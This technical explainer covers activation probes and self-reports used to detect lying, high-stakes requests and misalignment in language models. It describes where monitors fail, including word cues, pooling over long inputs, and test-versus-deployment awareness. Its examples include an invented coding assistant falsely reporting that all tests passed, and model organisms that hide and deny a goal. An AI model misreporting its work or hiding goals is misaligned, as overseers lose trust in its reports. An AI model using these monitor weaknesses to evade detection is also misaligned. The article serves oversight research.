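# Estimating safety-relevant outcomes from an AI system's own internal signals

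## What is estimated, from which signals, and how it is scored

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes numbers from inside an AI system and returns a probability that the system is, for example, lying, failing or helping with harm. It is one kind of estimator built on internal signals, meaning anything read from the system itself rather than from an outside judge. To build a probe, researchers record the signals alongside a label for what happened, collect thousands of these examples, and fit the classifier to them. Probes are appealing largely because they add very little computation, since they reuse numbers that a language model already computes in order to write. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) reports that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors that are medium-sized language models and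 perform about as well.

### One record

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to run a project's tests and report the result. An invented row for this case might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The request, followed by a test log in which 2 of 40 tests fail |
| Reply | A statement that all 40 tests passed |
| Activations | One list of numbers per token, taken at layer 16 |
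| Output probabilities | The probability the model gave to each token it wrote |
| Self-report | To "Did you answer truthfully?", 80% on "Yes" and 10% on "No" |
| Label | 1 (lie) |

The three kinds of internal signal are activations, output probabilities and self-reports. Researchers often reduce the last two to single numbers. For output probabilities, one such number is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. For self-reports, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the log-probability of the denying answer from that of the admitting one. In the invented row, this gives ln 0.10 − ln 0.80 = −2.08, a fairly firm denial.

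An outsider needs more access for some signals than for others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four language models. They started with the reply text, then added the word probabilities, and then the hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output. Only the first hidden layer they added proved crucial. On kinds of lie missing from the training data, deeper access did not always help.

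The 1 in the label field also needs a justification. If a researcher wrote both the test log and the false reply, the label follows from how the text was constructed. A researcher can instead use the model's self-report as the label, which would have been possible here if the model had admitted misreporting the log. A belief check establishes what the model treats as true when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. For example, a researcher could show it the same log without any pressure to please and ask how many tests failed. An outcome label records what the system did or what happened afterward. Hollinsworth and colleagues use outcome labels for agents, which are models that act through software tools. A second language model labels each action by whether it served the user's task or a hidden side task.

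These sources can give different labels for the same row. If the model misread the log, the reply is still labeled a lie by construction, while a belief check would show that it was an honest mistake. An estimator can only learn the definition of lying used to label its training data.

### From activations to a probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers, each vector has 4,096 numbers. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. Before the first layer, a token's vector encodes only which token it is. Each layer then adds information from earlier tokens, so in later layers the vector for a full stop can carry information about the whole sentence before it.

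Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) show this in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They gave small models pairs of chained arithmetic problems, one clean and one with a wrong intermediate result planted in an earlier step, and trained a classifier at each layer to tell the two apart from the last token's vector. At the bottom layer, the classifier did no better than chance because the vector contained only the token's identity. One layer up, it had already made most of its eventual gain.

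The basic probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant. For example, if $h = (0.8, -0.1, 0.6)$, $w = (1.5, -2.0, 0.5)$ and $b = -0.5$, the products are 1.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Adding these and $b$ gives 1.2, and the probe returns 0.77. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B does the same calculation with 4,096 weights.

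Training finds the weights that minimise the cross-entropy between the probe's outputs and the labels. For a row with label $y$ (1 or 0) the loss is

$$-\,[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

A lie that the probe scores at 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a lie that it scores at 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident errors dominate the total. Training the probe does not change the monitored model. Researchers usually try many layers and keep one that does well on examples set aside for choosing the layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 this way.

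So far $h$ has been one vector, but a 900-token conversation has 900 vectors at each layer, which is about 3.7 million numbers per layer in Llama-3.1-8B. Pooling reduces these to a single score. The probe then adds $b$ and applies the sigmoid.

| Pooling | Score over $T$ tokens | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $w \cdot h_T$ | A state that matters at one known moment, such as the answer to a follow-up question |
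| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t w \cdot h_t$ | A property spread over the whole text |
| Maximum | $\max_t \, w \cdot h_t$ | A short telling passage in a long text |
| Attention-weighted | $\sum_t a_t \,(v \cdot h_t)$, with $a_t = e^{q \cdot h_t} / \sum_s e^{q \cdot h_s}$ | A property that depends on some tokens more than others, where the probe has to learn which |

The attention-weighted version of the probe learns one list of weights, $q$, that sets how much each token counts, and another, $v$, that sets whether that token raises or lowers the probe's score.

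McKenzie and colleagues compared these methods on the task of spotting high-stakes conversations, such as a request for medical advice. Attention-weighted and mean pooling were among the best and the last token was consistently poor, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on context spread throughout it. Their texts were at most about 4,000 tokens long, and averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a longer prompt. For example, if positive scores indicate harm and a prompt contains 20 harmful tokens that score +5 each among harmless tokens that score −1, the mean is +0.2 for a prompt of 100 tokens but −0.99 for one of 10,000. The maximum is +5 in both. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem with probes they built at Google DeepMind to detect cyberattack requests. Their attention probes raised too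 many false alarms on long inputs, so they replaced the weighted average with a maximum. However, a single stray token can set off the maximum, and a longer text contains more tokens that might.

### Origins

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a way to study image classifiers. Probes can take measurements at many points in a network without changing it. In ResNet-50, a standard image model of the time, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The labels were picture categories, unrelated to safety. Work on self-reports began separately. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, asked Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters for the probability that an answer they had just proposed was correct,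 called P(True). They also trained models to estimate, before proposing any answer, what share of their sampled answers would be correct. They called this estimate P(IK), the probability of "I know". P(IK) partly generalized from trivia to arithmetic and code, but it was poorly calibrated there, meaning that its probabilities did not match how often the answers were correct.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used model activations to classify sentences as true or false. They fed 6,084 sentences on six topics to two models of about 7 billion parameters, then trained a small neural network on the activations from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it reached 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment does not fully support the title, because the models were reading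 sentences supplied to them, not lying. The classifier was also trained only on affirmative sentences, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that such classifiers fail on negated ones, a weakness the original test did not reveal. These papers are starting points and a poor guide to current performance. Hollinsworth and colleagues train on about 153,000 transcripts and probe models as large as Qwen3.5-397B, which has nearly 400 billion parameters.

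### Input, state and future event

The same formula can estimate quite different things, and success with one is weak evidence about another.

Some probes estimate a property of the input, such as whether a conversation is high-stakes or whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. These properties depend on the text alone, so the label is the same whichever model processes it. A person or another model that reads the text well enough could also estimate them, so the probe's main advantage is that it takes little compute.

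Other probes estimate a present state of the model, which the text may not reveal. Hollinsworth and colleagues built such a case with two model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known unwanted trait. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but one has it and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same form, so a reader cannot tell from the text which model is lying. A probe trained on their general dataset of falsehoods, and not on these denials, still ranked the lying denials above the honest ones almost perfectly.

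A third target is a future event, such as whether the final answer will be wrong. A probe that detects a problem now may not predict later failure. Goel and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic chains. At the best layer, their probes distinguished corrupted from clean chains almost without error in all five model variants, but the same probes were close to useless for predicting whether the model would recover from the corruption or give a wrong answer. Goel and colleagues describe the detected condition as a state of the ongoing computation. However, the planted error is in the text, so detecting it is close to estimating a property of the input, which may partly explain why it was so easy. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the problems came from templates. Even so, training a probe on corruption labels is clearly different from training it on failure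 labels, and predicting failures requires data that records which chains failed.

### Scoring an estimator

Suppose a probe has scored ten replies, of which four are lies. The numbers are invented.

| Reply | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | lie |
| B | 0.91 | honest |
| C | 0.88 | lie |
| D | 0.74 | lie |
| E | 0.62 | honest |
| F | 0.45 | honest |
| G | 0.40 | lie |
| H | 0.31 | honest |
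| I | 0.17 | honest |
| J | 0.05 | honest |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest reply. With 4 lies and 6 honest replies, there are 24 pairs. Of the lies, A outscores all 6 honest replies, C and D outscore 5 each, and G outscores 3. The lie scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

AUROC covers every threshold, but a deployed monitor needs a single one. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest replies that do. If no false alarm is acceptable, the threshold has to be above reply B's score, and the probe catches 1 lie in 4, for a TPR of 25% at an FPR of 0%. If one false alarm among the six honest replies is acceptable, the threshold can drop to 0.7 and the TPR rises to 75%.

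Published results also show that a probe with a high AUROC can miss most cases at a low FPR. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsified claims. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when false alarms were allowed on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when they were allowed on 1%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an average AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data and found 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR. For a monitor of heavy traffic, the TPR at a low FPR is usually more informative than the AUROC, but measuring it takes a lot of data. With 100 honest replies, a 1% FPR corresponds to a single false alarm.

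Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe in the table flags 3 of 4 lies and passes 4 of 6 honest replies, which gives (75% + 67%) / 2 = 71%. The averaging matters when one class is rare. If 5 replies in 100 are lies, a detector that never flags anything has a plain accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%.

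Both kinds of accuracy depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. If every score in the table were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.79, but no reply would reach 0.5 and the balanced accuracy would fall to 50%. Azaria and Mitchell had this problem when they tested their classifier on sentences that one of the models had written. With activations from layer 28 and a threshold of 0.5, it was right 64% of the time, because it called too many sentences true. They used 30% of the sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. Because rescaling the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, a high AUROC also does not guarantee that a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 90% chance of a lie. That depends on calibration and on the base rate, the share of lies in real use.

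### Whose text, and which rows to hold out

On-policy data is text that the monitored model itself produced. Off-policy data is text by people or other models that researchers feed through the monitored model to collect activations. The same transcript can therefore be on-policy for one model and off-policy for another. In the dataset of Hollinsworth and colleagues, about 3% of the rows are on-policy for Qwen3.5-122B, which wrote them, and none are on-policy for Qwen3.5-397B. The *AgentDecept* result above is also off-policy, because the deceptive agent was a Gemini model and the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed Gemini's transcripts. Whatever the probe detects is therefore part of how GLM represents another model's deception.

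Off-policy rows are much easier to make, since a researcher can write a lie to order and reuse it for every model, but it is less clear whether they are good enough. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did worse on sentences generated by the model itself than on most of the ready-made ones, but the generated sentences were also vaguer, so authorship may not be the cause. For example, human judges marked as false a claim that Lima averages one hour of sunshine a day, though it is true in winter. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) studies a related tool, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text with on-policy reasoning in one of its training tasks raised the benchmark score slightly, from 0.244 to 0.274 over three training runs. The probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues were trained almost entirely on off-policy text, yet they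 reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the actions of live agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which the agent also has a secret assignment. That is good evidence that off-policy training can work when the data are varied enough. It does not justify off-policy testing, because the model in use will be writing its own text.

The last choice is which rows to hold out for the test. Many datasets contain groups of near-copies. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, take one conversation with a truthful answer and one with a deceptive answer, then add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, so one source item becomes four rows. A random split would put some of these rows in training and others in the test, and the probe could score well by matching test conversations to ones in its training data. A grouped split keeps all rows from the same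 source on the same side. Goel and colleagues first split their 1,400 arithmetic chains without grouping, then repeated the analysis with whole base problems held out, and detection remained near-perfect. Some studies hold out more than single source items. Azaria and Mitchell held out entire topics. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between splits and drew every test set from a different distribution than the training data, which lacked some of the test categories, such as long inputs and known jailbreaks.

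## Datasets with labels fixed by construction, and how many examples they need

A researcher can choose a label first and then have a language model write text to fit it. This provides as many examples as the model can write, without waiting for a system to misbehave. However, the text may lack the property the researcher asked for, and it may reveal the label through wording that real cases would not share.

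### Writing high-stakes prompts

McKenzie and colleagues wanted example conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, and harmless ones for comparison. When they asked GPT-4o directly for both kinds, the results relied too much on particular words, so they split the work into steps.

1. GPT-4o wrote situations in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. The researchers varied the topic, the people involved and the kind of impact. For the environment, a school and permanent harm, GPT-4o described a class that finds a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea, and another class whose composting project is losing participants.
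2. For each pair of situations, GPT-4o wrote two prompts that someone might send to a chatbot. It had to make them as similar as the situations allowed. Both prompts in a pair had the same tone, style, language and approximate length, so an angry tone or a prompt in Hindi should not predict the label.
3. GPT-4o then rated the stakes of each finished prompt from 1 to 10, and its own confidence on the same scale. The researchers dropped prompts with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8.
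4. Finally, they trained a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only which words a text contains and how often. They looked up the words it relied on most, such as "minor" and "trivial", and removed prompts that contained the worst of them.

About 8,000 prompts remained. The third step checks the first weak point, since a prompt that GPT-4o wrote as high-stakes must also read as high-stakes afterward. This step also makes the data easier than real traffic, where many conversations would fall in the 4 to 7 range.

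The fourth step was only partly successful. A bag-of-words classifier reaches 88.9% accuracy on the training data, with "crisis" and "emergency" among the words that most strongly predict high stakes. Some difference in vocabulary is unavoidable, because descriptions of dangerous situations use different words from descriptions of composting. But a probe can use these differences to do well on this dataset without representing stakes at all, so it is important to test it on data from another source.

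### Transfer to six outside datasets

The outside data consisted of chats containing harmful requests, tool-use dialogues, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and multilingual prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o rated these texts in the same way, and McKenzie and colleagues again dropped the ambiguous ones and balanced the two classes.

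The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic prompts and averaged 0.916 on the six outside datasets. The probe still did far better than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than vocabulary. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model judge caught 55%.

GPT-4o labeled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have succeeded partly by learning GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The researchers checked this by rating 20 texts from each outside dataset themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of high-or-low judgments and with each other on 78%, so the labels are about as good as a person's. However, the samples were small, and agreement was lower on the multilingual prompts, at 75% with GPT-4o and 58% between people.

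The errors suggest that some word cues remained after filtering. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. It missed a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering". It also gave a harmful request lower scores when the request followed a question about a holiday in Barcelona, as one would expect from a probe that averages over tokens.

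A probe with these results can flag conversations for closer review, but it is not good enough to block users on its own. McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with probe scores nearest the median to a language-model judge, then averaged the judge's score with the probe's. They chose the median over 0.5 because the probe was imperfectly calibrated and tended to understate the stakes. Sending 40% of cases to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as running that judge on every case.

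They also tested how much a little real data would help. For the four datasets with development data, they took the probe trained on synthetic data and trained it further on a few examples from the same source as the test set, half of them high-stakes. The probe improved with as few as 32 examples, and with more it outperformed the best prompted judge, a 70-billion-parameter model. A probe trained on both synthetic and real data also beat one trained on the real examples alone, even when there were 256 of them. The language-model judges received no extra training, so this doesn't show that probes adapt better than judges.

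### Controlling what else differs

The composting and pollution prompts in McKenzie and colleagues' data differ in nearly every content word. A contrast set limits such differences by matching examples on everything except the feature of interest. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used contrast sets to look for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In one pair, a user asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated and offers "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. The two versions are identical except that the reply is A in one and B in the other. The researchers balanced the two options across each training set to stop the probe from learning the letters.

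Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler probe than logistic regression. They averaged the activations for each class and took the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. They scored new prompts along this direction with mean pooling. The best contrast-set probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, a benchmark that includes both test and deployment prompts. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, and a count of special characters gave 0.598, so the probe detected more than these two crude cues. However, 0.816 is probably somewhat too high, because they chose the best of 80 layers on the same benchmark.

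They then applied the probe to existing tests for deception. It classified as test-like all of the prompts in an insider-trading test, 94% in a test of deliberate underperformance, and 37% in a set of short scenarios called AI Liar. The model may recognize most of these tests as artificial. The probe may also be responding to formatting, since test-like prompts contained more structured elements and the probe misclassified real users' math questions. The training pairs do not settle this, because they isolate whether a reply affirms or denies that a test is under way, which is different from whether the model is being tested or used.

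The request is another confound when a probe is supposed to judge a model's reply. If every harmful request in the data gets a harmful answer, the probe can score perfectly by reading only the request. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that scores requests and replies separately at every token, and a dataset that labels them separately. In the synthetic part of the dataset, Ant Group paired unsafe requests with both harmful and safe answers, and benign requests with helpful answers.

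Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful answers to unsafe requests, 100 refusals of the same requests, and 100 helpful answers to benign requests. A probe that uses only the request cannot separate the first two groups, but it ranks both above the third. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for harmful answers is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75, compared with 1 if the refusals were left out. Adding 100 harmful answers to benign requests would lower it to 0.5, but the synthetic recipe includes no such cases. An AUROC of 0.75 on this kind of data is therefore not evidence that a probe uses the answer.

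Ant Group also generated benign requests that share topic and vocabulary with the harmful ones, to discourage reliance on keywords. However, a model trained to produce jailbreaks wrote the harmful requests, and an aligned model wrote the benign ones. Any difference in style between the two models would predict the label, and matching vocabulary does not necessarily remove that difference.

A single label for a whole reply is also a problem when a harmful answer opens with several harmless sentences, because training every token toward "unsafe" would teach the probe to flag ordinary openings. Ant Group gives more weight in the loss to tokens the probe already scores as risky. This concentrates training on the harmful passage in a harmful answer, and on the tokens most likely to cause a false alarm in a safe one. Scores early in training are mostly noise, so the weights stay nearly equal until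 the scores begin to spread out.

Labels can also be finer than "misaligned" or "not misaligned". *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misaligned behavior down into 18 indicators, which it describes as fine-grained cognitive processes. It trains linear probes to detect them, using multi-turn conversations generated by an automated pipeline. Across five kinds of misaligned behavior, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on benchmarks from outside the training distribution and matched a strong language-model judge. The tests included natural benign conversations and behavior that the researchers elicited from models, so the results are stronger evidence than a score on more generated conversations would be. However, generating a conversation guarantees only what its text depicts, and a model that produces similar text may not be going through the same process internally.

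### Six datasets of minimal pairs

The strictest way to control wording is to use minimal pairs, in which two examples share all their text except the part that decides the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets this way, each with at least a million training examples. They had first trained probes on 26 public safety datasets and found most of them unsuitable for studying how performance grows with data. They could also run a bag-of-words classifier on 14 of these, and it separated the labels with an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of those 14, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model already reached 0.90 or more with 32 labels.

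| Dataset | Shared by both examples | Part that changes | Label 1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Subject and sentence template | The stated fact's object | The statement is false |
| Sycophancy | The user's phrasing and the assistant's agreement | The user's claim | The assistant agrees with a false claim |
| Policy violation | A request, often with a reply | The policy clause | The content violates the clause |
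| General harm | Much of a request's wording | The words that make it harmful, with a median of seven changed | The request is harmful |
| Jailbreak | Text that pressures the model to comply, and a refusal | The request inside | The request is harmful |
| Prompt injection | A tool output, email or web page, and a refusal | The request inside | The request is harmful |

In the truth dataset, replacing "Army" with "Marine Corps" makes "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" false. The false answer is always the true answer for some other subject, so the probe cannot just learn that certain answers are wrong. Wu and Wei also restricted the facts to relations where a subject normally has one answer, because otherwise a swapped answer might also be true.

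The harm dataset was harder to control. Claude rewrote requests from public collections as a person might type them and wrote a harmless twin for each. In one pair, a question about printing twenty-pound notes at home becomes a question about printing stage money. While Claude wrote, a program counted the words that kept appearing on only one side and added instructions to use them on the other side in later pairs. Large imbalances remained. Out of about 520,000 pairs, those with "never" only on the harmful side outnumbered those with it only on the harmless side by 13,896. A later round of edits reduced this difference to 7,377. Minimal pairs weaken word cues and make them easier to measure, but some may remain.

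Labels fixed by construction also determine what the probe learns, which may be narrower than the dataset's name suggests. In the sycophancy data, the assistant agrees with the user in every example, so a probe that only recognizes false claims would score perfectly. The data includes no replies that correct the user, so it doesn't train the probe to tell correction from agreement. Both examples in a prompt-injection pair contain an injected instruction and differ only in how harmful that instruction is. These pairs don't train a probe to flag a harmless-looking instruction that diverts an agent from its task.

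### The two scaling laws

Wu and Wei used this data to study how a probe's performance depends on model size and the number of labels. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with ten training set sizes from 32 to a million labels. These were all base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They measured probe error, $E = 1 - \mathrm{AUROC}$, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect ranking.

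They compared a probe that reads the last token at a single layer with one that reads every layer, scores every token and takes the maximum of the smoothed scores. They call the second probe CC++, after Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the first has 3,584 weights and the second about 100,000.

The first law describes the error that remains when labels are plentiful. This floor falls as a power of model size:

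$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the floor for a model with one billion parameters, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the floor falls as $N$ grows. For CC++ on the truth dataset with the Qwen2.5 models, $A = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.22$, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14% ($2^{-0.22} \approx 0.86$).

The second law describes how the error falls from chance to the floor as the number of labels $D$ grows:

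$$E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 - E(N)) \, \frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

The bracket is the distance between chance and the floor, and the fraction is the share of that distance the probe still has to cover. The fraction is 1 with no labels and falls to one half when the number of labels $D$ reaches $B/\sqrt{N}$, so larger models reach this point with fewer labels. For Qwen2.5, $B = 3{,}400$.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the floor is $0.15 \times 7^{-0.22} = 0.098$ and the halfway point is $3{,}400 / \sqrt{7}$, or about 1,285 labels. With 1,000 labels, the remaining share is 1,285 / 2,285 = 0.56. The predicted error is then 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.56 = 0.32.

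| Labels | Share of distance remaining | Predicted error | Equivalent AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The first tenfold increase in labels reduces the error by 0.18, and the next hundredfold increase reduces it by less than 0.05. The laws predict an error of about 0.08 for a 72-billion-parameter model with 10,000 labels, which is lower than the 7-billion-parameter model could reach with any number of labels.

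One can also solve the second law for the number of labels that a target error $E^*$ requires:

$$D = \frac{B}{\sqrt{N}} \cdot \frac{0.5 - E^*}{E^* - E(N)}$$

The 7-billion-parameter model would need about 15,000 labels to reach an error of 0.13 and 41,000 to reach 0.11. It can't reach 0.09, which is below the estimated floor of 0.098. Near the floor, the number of labels needed is very sensitive to that estimate. If the true floor were 0.105, reaching an error of 0.11 would take about 100,000 labels.

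The predictions for 1,000 and 10,000 labels are rough guides. The size law came within 0.012 of every Qwen2.5 model at a million labels. Over all 70 combinations of model size and label count, however, the second law had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.030 and a maximum error of 0.115, so the large errors must come from smaller training sets. They arise partly because the second law uses one constant $B$ for every model size. When Wu and Wei fitted the halfway point separately for each model, they found 8,200 labels for the smallest and 240 for the largest, while the shared constant implies about 4,800 and 400.

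The constants also do not carry over between model families or tasks. With CC++ on the truth dataset, doubling the model size multiplies the floor by 0.76 for Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 for Ministral-3. At 8 billion parameters, the halfway point is about 140 labels for Qwen3.5 and 1,200 for Qwen2.5. On policy violations, $\alpha$ is as low as 0.04 for the Gemma-4 models, so doubling the size reduces the error by only about 3%. Anyone who uses the laws has to refit them, and on Qwen2.5 the estimate of $\alpha$ settled only with about four model sizes spanning a tenfold range.

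### Predicting larger models

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smaller models in a family and predicting the error of the next larger model. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models came within 0.02 in 54% of cases. The laws are a useful improvement on the line, but when the measured error is 0.10, a miss of 0.02 is still a fifth of it.

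They then used the laws to choose between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. In one example, the laws predicted that reaching an error of 0.13 would take 14,900 labels on the 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 on the 14-billion-parameter one. Multiplying parameters by labels gives a total about 5% lower for the larger model, and the measurements confirmed that its total was lower. Across 45 such decisions, the laws were right in 73%, compared with 58% for the best simple rule, which moves to a larger model once the current learning curve flattens. That is a difference of about seven decisions, and the test included only cases where one option's total was at least twice the other's. The total also leaves out the cost of producing labels, which could easily be the largest expense when people do the labeling.

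Choosing a probe may be the most practical application of the laws. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, they predicted that the last-token probe would be better below 9,300 labels and CC++ above that. The measured crossing was at 9,100. Over 200 random combinations of model and label count, choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. Switching from the last-token probe to CC++ at 10,000 labels did so 68% of the time and requires no fitting. McKenzie and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Plain averaging did better on small training sets, and their attention-weighted probe became the best only with enough data.

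All of these results come from test data made in the same way as the training data. For the truth and sycophancy datasets, Wu and Wei held out entire relations, such as who is married to whom, so the probe was tested on kinds of fact it had not trained on. For the other four datasets, they held out only the content or the pair. For example, the jailbreak test examples use the same 261 templates and encodings as the training examples. The floor is therefore the lowest error a probe can reach on data made in the same way, and real attacks written in another style could produce a much higher error.

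McKenzie and colleagues' results show how large that difference can be. Their probe's error was more than eight times as high on outside data as on its synthetic test. The probe had nearly solved that test, so the second law implies that more synthetic labels would have helped little. A few dozen examples from the setting of use did reduce the error on outside data. Larger models may also help. The average error on the same outside datasets was 0.113 for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.084 for one on Llama-3.3-70B, a reduction of roughly 9% per doubling of model size. Because this compares two models from slightly different releases, it is only a hint that larger models still help when the data changes.

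The laws also come from base models, while a deployed monitor would read a model that has had further training. Wu and Wei tested the assistant versions of Qwen2.5, using the last-token probe on the truth dataset. The error was lower than for the base models at every size and fell slightly faster, with $\alpha$ at 0.30 compared with 0.27. This is encouraging, but it covers only one model family, one task and the simpler probe.

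### When positives are rare

A minimal-pair dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative examples. But a developer with ten confirmed cases of sabotage and millions of ordinary transcripts has to decide how many of the ordinary transcripts to use.

The difference-in-means probe that Nguyen and colleagues used makes the trade-off easy to see. Its direction is the gap between two averages, and each average is less noisy when it includes more examples. If the examples are independent and both classes are equally spread out, the sampling variance of the gap is proportional to

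$$\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives.

| Positives | Negatives | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.100 |

Throwing away negatives to balance the classes is therefore wasteful, since keeping 100 of them nearly halves the variance. Beyond 100, extra negatives improve the direction only a little, and ten more positives improve it more than any number of extra negatives. Ten paraphrases of the same incident do not count as ten positives, because they are not independent. More negatives are still useful for covering the variety of ordinary traffic and for setting a threshold at a low false positive rate.

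Logistic regression also needs the classes reweighted when positives are rare. With 10 positives and 1,000 negatives, the positives supply only about 1% of the terms in the loss, so a probe can achieve a low loss by giving every example a low score. Weighting each positive 100 times as heavily gives the two classes equal total weight. The probe's scores then no longer reflect how rare the positives are, so a developer cannot read them as probabilities without a correction.

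Synthetic positives can partly make up for a shortage of real ones. In the experiment with 32 deployment examples, only 16 were high-stakes, and they helped because the probe had already trained on thousands of generated prompts. McKenzie and colleagues also tried mixing the deployment examples into the synthetic data, repeating each one five times so that the larger set would not outweigh them. This worked slightly less well than training on the synthetic data first and the deployment examples afterward.

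## What models report about themselves, tested against behaviour

Labeling an example by asking the model takes even less work than generating text to fit a label, because it needs no invented scenario or judge. It can also cover behavior that nobody has recorded yet. The answers can serve as labels or as one of an estimator's input signals. Either way, they are useful only if they track what that particular model does.

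### Forms of self-report

| Form | Example of a question | What it can be checked against |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | How sure are you of this answer, from 0 to 100? | Whether the answer was correct |
| Predicted rate | How often would you drop a correct answer if a user objected? | The rate measured over many trials |
| Admission | Did you misreport the test log? | A record of what the model did |
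| Probability of "yes" | The same question, scored by the probability of "Yes" and "No" | The same record |

The probability a model gives to "Yes" contains information that its written answer leaves out. Two denials can read the same even if the model gave "Yes" a probability of 20% in one case and 0.1% in the other. An estimator that uses these probabilities can rank the first denial as more suspicious. Kadavath and colleagues' P(True) is the same kind of probability, applied to whether an answer is correct.

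A predicted rate is more demanding than a statement of confidence or an admission because it concerns behavior across many situations rather than a single answer or action.

### Predicted and measured rates

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested predicted rates on nine evaluations. These cover exam knowledge and eight kinds of conduct, such as giving in to users, lying under pressure and breaking an employer's rules.

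Each evaluation is divided into conditions. For sycophancy, a condition is one exam subject. The model answers 20 questions on that subject, and after each answer a user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. The model also predicts this rate. The score is the Pearson correlation $r$ between predicted and measured rates across subjects, which is 1 when the two rise together in a straight line and around 0 when they are unrelated.

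Correlation does not measure the overall level of the predictions. Suppose a model abandons 20%, 30% and 40% of its correct answers in three subjects and predicts 5%, 15% and 25%. The correlation is 1, although every prediction is 15 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar report that error separately, as signed bias. A model that predicts 0% for every subject gets a score of zero because its predictions do not rank the subjects.

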